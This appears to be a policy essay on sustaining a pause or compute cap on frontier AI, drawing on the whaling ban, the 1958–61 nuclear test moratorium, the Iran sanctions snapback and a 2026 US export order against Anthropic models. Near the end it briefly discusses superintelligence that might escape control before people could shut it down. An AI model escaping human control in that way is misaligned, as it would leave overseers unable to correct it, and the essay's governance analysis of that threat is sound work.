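| Years the pause must last | 5% a year | 2.5% a year | 2%, rising by a point a year |
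|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 81% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 51% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 8% |
| 30 | 21% | 47% | 0.4% |

The 5% figure is an assumption. It implies that half of such pauses would collapse within 13.5 years, about as long as the Washington Naval Treaty lasted. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty each lasted about 30 years.

Estimates of how long the safety work would take differ by more than a factor of ten. Amodei would value even an extra year or two, while Barnett and Scher think the research could take decades. Some of MIRI's leaders would use the time to make human researchers more intelligent, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. If a pause had a 5% risk of collapsing each year, it would probably outlast a five-year research programme but probably not a twenty-year one.

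Halving the yearly risk of collapse would raise a pause's chance of lasting twenty years from 36% to 60%. At the original risk, a pause has the same 60% chance of lasting ten years, so halving the risk helps about as much as doubling the speed of the research. Anyone who expects the research to take decades therefore has a strong reason to work on keeping the pause popular.

The risk probably doesn't stay constant. If cheaper training and growing impatience raise it each year, a short pause may do better than the 5% model predicts and a long one far worse. The risk could also fall as governments and companies get used to the limits and those who lost most from them stop opposing them.

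### The whaling moratorium

The ban on commercial whaling has lasted 40 years, although its text makes it sound temporary. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted 25 to 7 to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* calls the measure a pause. It explains that members could not agree on catch limits because the science was uncertain, and also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The California Coastal Commission (2010) gives more weight to public outrage in the 1970s, which grew into a global campaign.

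In the text, the commission promised a review based on "the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it would assess the effects of the ban and "consider modification of this provision". It did not promise to allow any whaling if the assessment was favourable.

The scientists eventually produced a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch, which the commission had lacked. The commission endorsed the method in 1994 but put off using it until members also agreed on a wider scheme that included inspectors and observers. Animal People's *Whales for missiles*, an article in a campaigning newspaper from about that time, predicted that the ban would end in perhaps less than a year, but the talks on the wider scheme reached an impasse in 2006.

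Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes. That rule made the ban hard to adopt and even harder to lift. The commission now has 89 members, so if all of them voted, 23 could keep the ban in place.

Countries that wanted to hunt found ways around it:

- Norway used a clause that exempts any member that formally objects to a new limit. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and a 1995 resolution of the International Whaling Commission noted that the hunt was going on at that moment.
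- Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban.
- Japan dropped its objection under American pressure, then gave itself permits under a clause that allows killing whales for research. It took several hundred a year and, as the Animal Welfare Institute (2018) complained, allowed the sale of the meat.

In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's research programme in the Southern Ocean broke the whaling convention. Japan had spent years asking for a small interim quota for four coastal whaling communities. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Press release* (2011), Japan did not demand a vote during talks on the commission's future, in a spirit of cooperation, and was disappointed with the result. In 2018 it proposed resuming commercial whaling of abundant stocks and lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission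 on June 30, 2019, stopped hunting in the Antarctic, and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

Governments still disagree about the whaling ban. At the commission's 2026 meeting, Antigua and Barbuda, which had voted for the ban in 1982, proposed a resolution to reopen the way to commercial whaling, then withdrew it on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Iceland's government, by contrast, plans a bill in February 2027 that would end commercial whaling permanently (Williams 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*).

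For most members of the International Whaling Commission, the question had changed from how many whales a hunt could safely take to whether anyone should hunt them. The same could happen with AI, since some supporters of a pause already think nobody should ever build superintelligence. The commission also added a second condition after scientists had met the first, which gave Japan a reasonable complaint even if requiring observers on whaling ships was a good idea.

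The ban on commercial whaling survived largely because few people still needed whale products. A pause on frontier AI would hold back one of the world's most valuable industries, so the pressure to break it would be much greater. The whaling commission could also tolerate a few countries that kept hunting, because their catch did not endanger anyone else. An AI pause could not let even three countries train frontier models under a formal objection, because those models could endanger every other country. If it used the whaling commission's voting rule and exemptions, it would be more likely to collapse than to last 40 years. Scientists can also estimate the number of whales, but nobody can measure the danger of a model that has not been built.

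### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The first halt to nuclear testing lasted less than three years. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. Eisenhower said those tests had released the United States from its promise, but he continued the suspension.

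The three governments had signed nothing and had no inspectors. At Geneva they argued mostly about verification. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had agreed on a worldwide network of control posts, which they thought could identify most underground explosions above five kilotons. Early in 1959, American officials presented new data suggesting that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed. The two sides never agreed on how many suspicious events inspectors could investigate on site.

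Meanwhile, the commitments weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the American pledge expire and promised only to give notice before testing again. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion in history. Soviet engineers must have prepared the series while diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. In March 1962, President Kennedy said that the country would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium". He also complained that a free society could not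 keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

A voluntary pause among AI companies would resemble this arrangement more than an inspected treaty would. An AI pause would probably be harder to maintain, though, because a state could resume training in secret on chips it already had for running existing models, while other countries could detect a large nuclear test in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away. The first to resume training might also gain a lead that others could not close, whereas in 1961 both sides already had enough bombs to deter each other.

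The public had a clearer reason to support the nuclear test moratorium than it would have to support an AI pause, because scientists were finding radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth. Models under a compute cap might never cause harm that is as easy to measure.

### Whether a pause could become permanent

Some people fear that a pause would never end. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was among the first to warn about superintelligence, worries that concern could grow until all AI development became taboo or illegal. Humanity would then lose the benefits of AI and might suffer some other catastrophe that AI could have prevented. Many countries' bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing have no planned end.

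Others expect investment to fall during a pause. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that only cheaper chips and rising investment drive AI progress. Because investment depends on momentum, a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding, and leave cheaper chips as the only source of progress. According to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, the computing power that a given sum buys has historically doubled every two and a half years, a 16-fold rise in a decade. Developers' computing budgets have recently grown about fourfold a year, so with cheaper chips alone, two years of growth at the recent rate would take ten.

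That forecast depends on investors leaving altogether. They might not, since companies could keep selling access to their existing models. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which one company would move its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if its example did not persuade others to pause. The fear of a funding collapse also conflicts with the fear that chips will pile up during a pause, since less investment would mean fewer chips.

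Advocates of a pause find it odd to fear that it would become permanent. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. Grace compares the worry to a person on fire objecting to being put out in case they can never get warm again. The nuclear test moratorium supports this view, since both governments resumed testing within weeks once they wanted to. The whaling moratorium does not, but the market for whale products had shrunk, and nothing suggests that people would lose interest in AI.

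PauseAI's answer is to state in advance when development should resume and to restrict only the largest general models. Both ideas are sensible, but the details undermine them. PauseAI would resume development when developers can build "provably safe" AI, which many people in the field consider unachievable, so this condition could make the pause permanent. Its limits also cover any general model expected to exceed GPT-4, which by now includes many small and cheap models.

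*AI pause can be the best course of action* accepts that restarting might be politically hard, but argues that critics should judge the best pause advocates could realistically get, including any measures to make restarting easier, rather than the worst version. That is fair, provided advocates also account for the chance of getting something worse.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous training for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research. A pause of several decades looks much less feasible to Carlsmith, mainly because governments can't reliably detect secret work on algorithms. Carlsmith also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but doubts that humanity could hold to that choice, since any restrictions would be too easy to evade. On this view, a pause that nobody planned to end would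 be more likely to fail than to last forever.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Carlsmith also objects to very high absolute standards for ending a pause, because waiting has its own risks. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's wait must lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile for someone who counts only people alive today. For someone who counts only humanity's survival, the threshold is 0.1 points.

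A 2026 analysis by Bostrom takes the first view and generally favours a delay of a few years at most. It assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and expects several years of delay to be worthwhile, perhaps many more.

These calculations describe an ideal pause that people can end whenever they choose. A real one might collapse first, and developers would then race ahead without any tests. Suppose a collapse would make catastrophe 20 percentage points more likely than an orderly ending would. A 5% yearly chance of collapse then adds one point to the cost of each year's wait, which is more than either of Carlsmith's background risks. If the chance of an AI catastrophe starts at 20% and research halves it every three years, the best time for an orderly ending is roughly:

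| Yearly chance of collapse | Counting only people alive today | Counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 16 years |
| 2.5% | 5 years | 8 years |
| 5% | 3½ years | 5½ years |

The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how much more risk a fragile pause can force people to accept. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would end an unbreakable pause when the remaining risk was about 0.5%, but would have to end it at almost 6% if the pause had a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The calculation also assumes that research makes steady progress. If research achieved nothing for ten years and then solved the problem, a pause that ended after five years would not have reduced the risk.

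### Ways to keep a pause alive

Nobody has measured how much any remedy lowers the yearly risk of collapse, but past agreements provide some evidence. Sharing benefits has the best record. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-damaging chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology, and nearly every state has joined.

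For a pause on AI, the equivalent would be cheap access to the best existing models, especially for medicine and education. This might keep many countries in the agreement, although wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse the models. It would do little to keep the United States or China in, because they already have strong models and would be giving up the chance to lead.

There is also some evidence for exempting low-risk uses early. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. None of the three has tested above ground since, so the narrower limit has lasted more than 60 years, while an earlier full halt lasted less than three. The major drawback was that they went on to carry out more than a thousand tests underground. The whaling commission has always let indigenous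 communities hunt for their own needs, and the United States, Russia and Denmark, which all have such communities, are still members. Japan asked for an exemption for its coastal towns, did not get it and left. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Exemptions need narrow wording, as Japan's research permits showed. An AI agreement might safely allow new models that only read medical scans or predict protein structures, but a general exemption for "scientific" training would be open to the same abuse. Carlsmith expects governments to be more willing to adopt a pause that allows harmless uses and has a serious plan for approving further development.

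Scheduled public reviews have a mixed record. The whaling commission promised a review, and its scientists did the work, but no rule required the members to act on the result. The Montreal Protocol's regular assessments have repeatedly led its parties to change their limits. A review of an AI pause should therefore end in a recorded vote on a specific proposal, and any government that votes against it should publish its reasons. A sunset clause would also force a decision, but the pause could lapse by accident.

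Published measures of progress have the least evidence behind them. People could see that the Montreal Protocol was working because instruments could track ozone-damaging chemicals in the air. Safety research has no comparable measurement, and any score that decided when training could resume would invite gaming. The parties could still report how many problems on an agreed list researchers had solved and how many planted faults auditors had found. Honest figures might hasten the pause's collapse, since governments that learned after ten years that researchers had solved two problems out of twelve might leave sooner, though they would at least know how much danger remained.

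## Reimposing limits after training has resumed

Governments may be more willing to raise a compute cap early if they know they can lower it again quickly. Snapback rules are meant to make that possible by restoring lifted limits without a new negotiation. Drafters must decide what triggers a snapback, who may invoke it, how much proof they need, how long the process takes, which limits return and how those limits later end. The fullest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Governments invoked its snapback provision ten years later and still disagree about whether it took effect.

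### How the Iran snapback worked

Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, including those that the UN Security Council had imposed in six resolutions. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Russia or China could normally have stopped the sanctions from returning. Resolution 2231, which the council adopted unanimously in July 2015, avoided this by having the council vote on whether to continue the relief, so that a veto would bring the sanctions back.

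The resolution's text, printed in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the steps:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The council has 30 days to vote on continuing the relief. If no member proposes a resolution within ten days, the council's president must do so.
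3. If the council does not adopt the resolution, all six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

The standard of proof was low, since the notifying state needed only to believe that another had broken its commitments. That state could stop the process by reporting within the 30 days that the parties had resolved the issue. Companies would not face retroactive penalties for lawful contracts they had signed with Iran before the sanctions returned. The whole arrangement would expire on October 18, 2025, unless a state had used the snapback by then.

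Iran stated on the record that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. Using the snapback could therefore end the deal it was meant to protect.

### The return of sanctions in 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. When the United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, almost all the other council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger the snapback until August 28, 2025, 51 days before their right to do so expired. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, cooperated with inspectors and addressed concerns about its uranium, but concluded that Iran had not met these conditions.

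On September 19 the council rejected a resolution to continue the relief, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which lost by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of September 27, and the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) announced that Britain had reapplied 121 designations of people and organisations.

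Russia, China and Iran do not accept that the sanctions were reimposed. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), Russia and China dispute the three European states' standing to start the process, and argue that all the sanctions ended permanently on October 18. China also blames the American withdrawal for Iran's violations. The Europeans reply that the resolution required only a participant's notification. That is a fair reading, since the text does not disqualify a participant that is itself accused of breaking the deal.

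The dispute has severely weakened enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, and Russia and China have blocked its reports and the appointment of eight experts to monitor compliance. In September 2026 it still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later the two countries vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate that 11 Security Council members had voted for, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

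The reversed veto protected the decision to restore sanctions but not the institutions needed to enforce them. An AI agreement could avoid that problem by keeping its inspectors, chip register and budget in place after the cap rises, so that nobody has to vote to re-establish them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was much faster. On June 12, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The order covered access by any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

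Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

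Neither provision fit well. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see a model's answers but never its weights. The government could reply that people can train a rival model on those answers, but the essay argues that this probably does not make access an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

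On June 26 Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

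The government moved quickly partly because it skipped outside review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress that such letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The evidence behind the order was disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Even so, a government that acts within hours will sometimes respond to a false alarm.

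The episode shows that the US government can make a company withdraw a hosted model, which users reach over the internet while its weights stay on the company's computers, but not that it could stop a training run. An American company training a model in the United States with American staff may not be exporting anything, so a government that promised other states a snapback would need a law authorising it to halt training. Its legislature should pass that law before the cap rises, because developers with larger models to protect would lobby hard against it afterwards.

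### Designing a snapback for a compute cap

| Choice | Iran deal | Order against Anthropic | A possible rule for an AI cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant non-performance | Risk of foreign military use | A suspected violation, or evidence that models at the new cap are dangerous |
| Who may invoke it | Any state in the deal | One government department | Either leading power, or the technical body |
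| Standard of proof | The state's own belief | The department's own judgement | Reasonable suspicion for a short freeze, stronger evidence for a lasting limit |
| Time allowed | 30 days | About 90 minutes | Freeze within a day, decision within 30 days |
| What returns | All six sanctions resolutions | Not applicable, since the controls were new | The last cap that models passed, lowered for better algorithms |
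| How it ends | A new council resolution, open to veto | A letter from the department | Models pass the evaluation gate again |

Dangerous test results and violations of the cap need different remedies. If tests show that models at the new cap are dangerous, lowering the cap for everyone removes the source of the danger. But if one state has broken the cap, lowering it mainly restrains the states that were obeying it. The violator might ignore the lower cap too and extend its lead.

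When a country violates the agreement, the better parallel with Iran is the return of penalties. For example, if Washington had relaxed its chip export controls as part of the agreement, the controls could return automatically when China broke the cap. It is harder to think of a comparable penalty that China could impose on the United States.

Restoring a cap also restrains the state that asks for it, whereas Iran's accusers gave up little beyond some trade. This should discourage the leading country from raising false alarms, but it discourages a country several months behind much less, since it might welcome a freeze while it caught up. A freeze should therefore lapse after 30 days unless the accuser produces evidence, and a state that repeatedly raises false alarms could lose the right to call a freeze alone.

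The parties would also have to lower the old cap to account for better algorithms, as they would after a failed test. Suppose they raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 3×10²⁴ FLOP and return it to 10²⁴ a year later, when training has become ten times as efficient. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then be more capable than the first models trained under the higher cap.

A full stop would be easier to check, but governments might hesitate to impose something so drastic. The Iran snapback offered no milder option, which may be one reason the Europeans waited about six years after the first violations to trigger it.

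### Whether the response comes in time

A snapback can stop a forbidden training run only if detection, decision and enforcement together take less time than the run does. Suppose a run lasts 90 days. If inspectors need 30 days to notice it, governments need 30 more to decide and enforcement takes 10, training stops on day 70. If inspectors notice it after day 50, the run finishes before anyone can stop it.

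Even stopping on day 70 may be too late, because the model may become dangerous well before the planned end of training. By day 70 the run has used 78% of its planned computation, and developers save copies of a model as they train it.

Suppose the same run is planned to reach three times the cap and proceeds at a steady speed. It passes the cap on day 30. If inspectors notice immediately but deciding to stop the run and enforcing the decision take 40 days, it reaches 2.3 times the cap. If inspectors can halt it within two days and settle any dispute afterwards, it exceeds the cap by at most 7%.

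Freezing first is reasonable because a mistaken freeze does limited damage. The developer loses time and money but can resume from a saved copy. If letting a dangerous run continue would be 50 times as harmful as a needless freeze, inspectors should order a freeze whenever they think the chance of danger is above about 2%. Mistakenly restoring a limit for years would do much more damage, so that decision should require stronger evidence.

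Large data centres leave governments little time to deliberate. At full speed, a million H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over a day, though real training is slower, often by a factor of two or three. Inspectors would therefore need to be at known sites already, with authority to cut the power without waiting for ministers to meet. A hidden site would probably have fewer chips, so governments would have longer to act once they found it.

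The time written into the rules can also understate how long it takes to reimpose limits. The Iran snapback took 30 days once it began, but three governments that agreed with each other took years to begin it. OpenAI took at least five days to start its second pause after the incident that prompted it, even though it controlled all the computers involved.

### Using breakout time to set the cap

A proposal published shortly before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi would set the limit with this delay in mind. It borrows the term "breakout time" from the Iran deal, whose negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the most capable permitted models to gravely dangerous ones.

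The proposal aims for an estimated breakout time of two to three years. Its author would accept an actual breakout time of one year, but expects the estimates to be poor and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment because existing models help researchers build better ones, while enriched uranium doesn't speed up further enrichment. A higher limit therefore leaves a violator with less progress to make before reaching dangerous capabilities, and also lets the violator make that progress faster.

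The simplest version of the calculation considers only computing power. Let F be the training compute at which models become dangerous, s the number of operations a violator could perform each day, and R the days needed to detect and stop the run. If the violator continues training a model that is already at the cap, the highest cap that leaves enough time is

C = F − s × R.

Suppose the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP:

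| H100s the violator could use | Highest cap with a 70-day response | Highest cap with a 7-day response |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.4×10²⁶ | 9.9×10²⁶ |
| 50,000 | 7.0×10²⁶ | 9.7×10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 4.0×10²⁶ | 9.4×10²⁶ |
| 200,000 | None | 8.8×10²⁶ |

With 200,000 chips, a violator could train a dangerous model from scratch in less than 70 days, so no cap would leave enough time to respond. The parties would have to respond faster or restrict the number of chips. A faster response would also let them set a higher cap, which would give developers a reason to support intrusive inspections.

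These figures are far too precise to use directly, because nobody knows F, the amount of training compute at which models become dangerous. If F were 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a cap of 4×10²⁶ would leave only 12 days, instead of 70, before a developer with 100,000 chips could reach it. Better algorithms would also reduce F. A threefold improvement in a year would lower it from 10²⁷ to about 3.3×10²⁶, which is below that cap.

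The proposal's longer margin, two years before a violator could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, would be much harder to achieve. The parties would have to keep any violator below about 16,000 H100s, even if it started from nothing. The author thinks fully automated AI research could be only one to two years away at current rates, and so proposes destroying the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6. Few governments would agree to that, and the gain in breakout time would be uncertain because others could not confirm that every copy was gone.

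### What reimposed limits cannot undo

| Result of resuming | Can a snapback reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Permission for future large runs | Yes, at monitored sites |
| A run in progress | It can stop the run, but saved copies remain |
| Public access to a hosted model | Yes, within hours |
| Rival models trained on the hosted model's answers | No |
| Copied or published weights | No |
| Published training methods | No |
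| New chips and data centres | Partly, since owners can disconnect them but also reconnect them |

Restoring old rules can leave in place what was built up in the meantime, as it did in Iran. By September 2025 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was 48 times the deal's limit and entirely outside international monitoring, according to a statement by the three European governments, quoted in IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025). Renewed sanctions could pressure Iran to give up the uranium, but could not remove it.

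Copied AI weights would be harder to recover than uranium in one respect, because anyone who has the file can duplicate it. Access to a hosted model is easier to withdraw, but its release cannot be fully undone. Anyone who collected Fable 5's answers during the three days it was public before the order could keep them. A longer release would give rivals more time to gather enough answers to train on.

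The parties could first relax the limits that would be easiest to reimpose. They might start by allowing a larger training run at a monitored site and keeping the resulting model there for testing. If it passed, they could permit hosted access, with limits on how many answers any one customer could collect. Publishing the weights or the training methods would come last. Keeping the methods secret would make it harder for independent researchers to find faults, so outside evaluators would need access from the start.

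### How much earlier the cap could rise

A snapback justifies accepting more risk only to the extent that it would prevent harm. Suppose raising the cap while the danger remains would do nine times as much harm as waiting needlessly. Without a snapback, the parties should raise the cap when they think the chance of danger is below 10%. If a snapback has a 90% chance of working in time, and would prevent 80% of the harm if it did, it reduces the expected harm by 72%, and the parties could accept a 28% chance of danger. If it would prevent only 20% of the harm, they could accept only about a 12% chance.

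The case for relaxing limits earlier is therefore fairly strong for a modest increase at a few monitored sites where the weights stay on site, but weak for models whose weights developers intend to publish. For superintelligence that might escape control, the case depends on whether people could still shut the system down after noticing the problem. If MIRI's researchers are right that the first serious failure would be irreversible, the parties would have to reimpose limits before that failure, and they would need nearly as much evidence of safety before relaxing them as they would if they had no power to reimpose them.

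The parties to a pause might overestimate their willingness to reimpose limits. Once larger models had customers and governments depended on them, reimposing the old cap would hurt more than keeping it would have. The Europeans' long delay in restoring UN sanctions on Iran suggests that a legal right to restore limits is weak evidence that anyone will do so promptly.

Before raising the cap, the parties could rehearse by ordering a freeze on a real training run in each country without warning. The drill would have to include the ministers' decision as well as the engineers' work, and the time it took would be a better estimate of R than the treaty's deadlines. If a freeze that was supposed to take one day took three weeks, the parties would have to set the cap low enough to allow three weeks for a freeze, or delay raising it until a later drill went faster.
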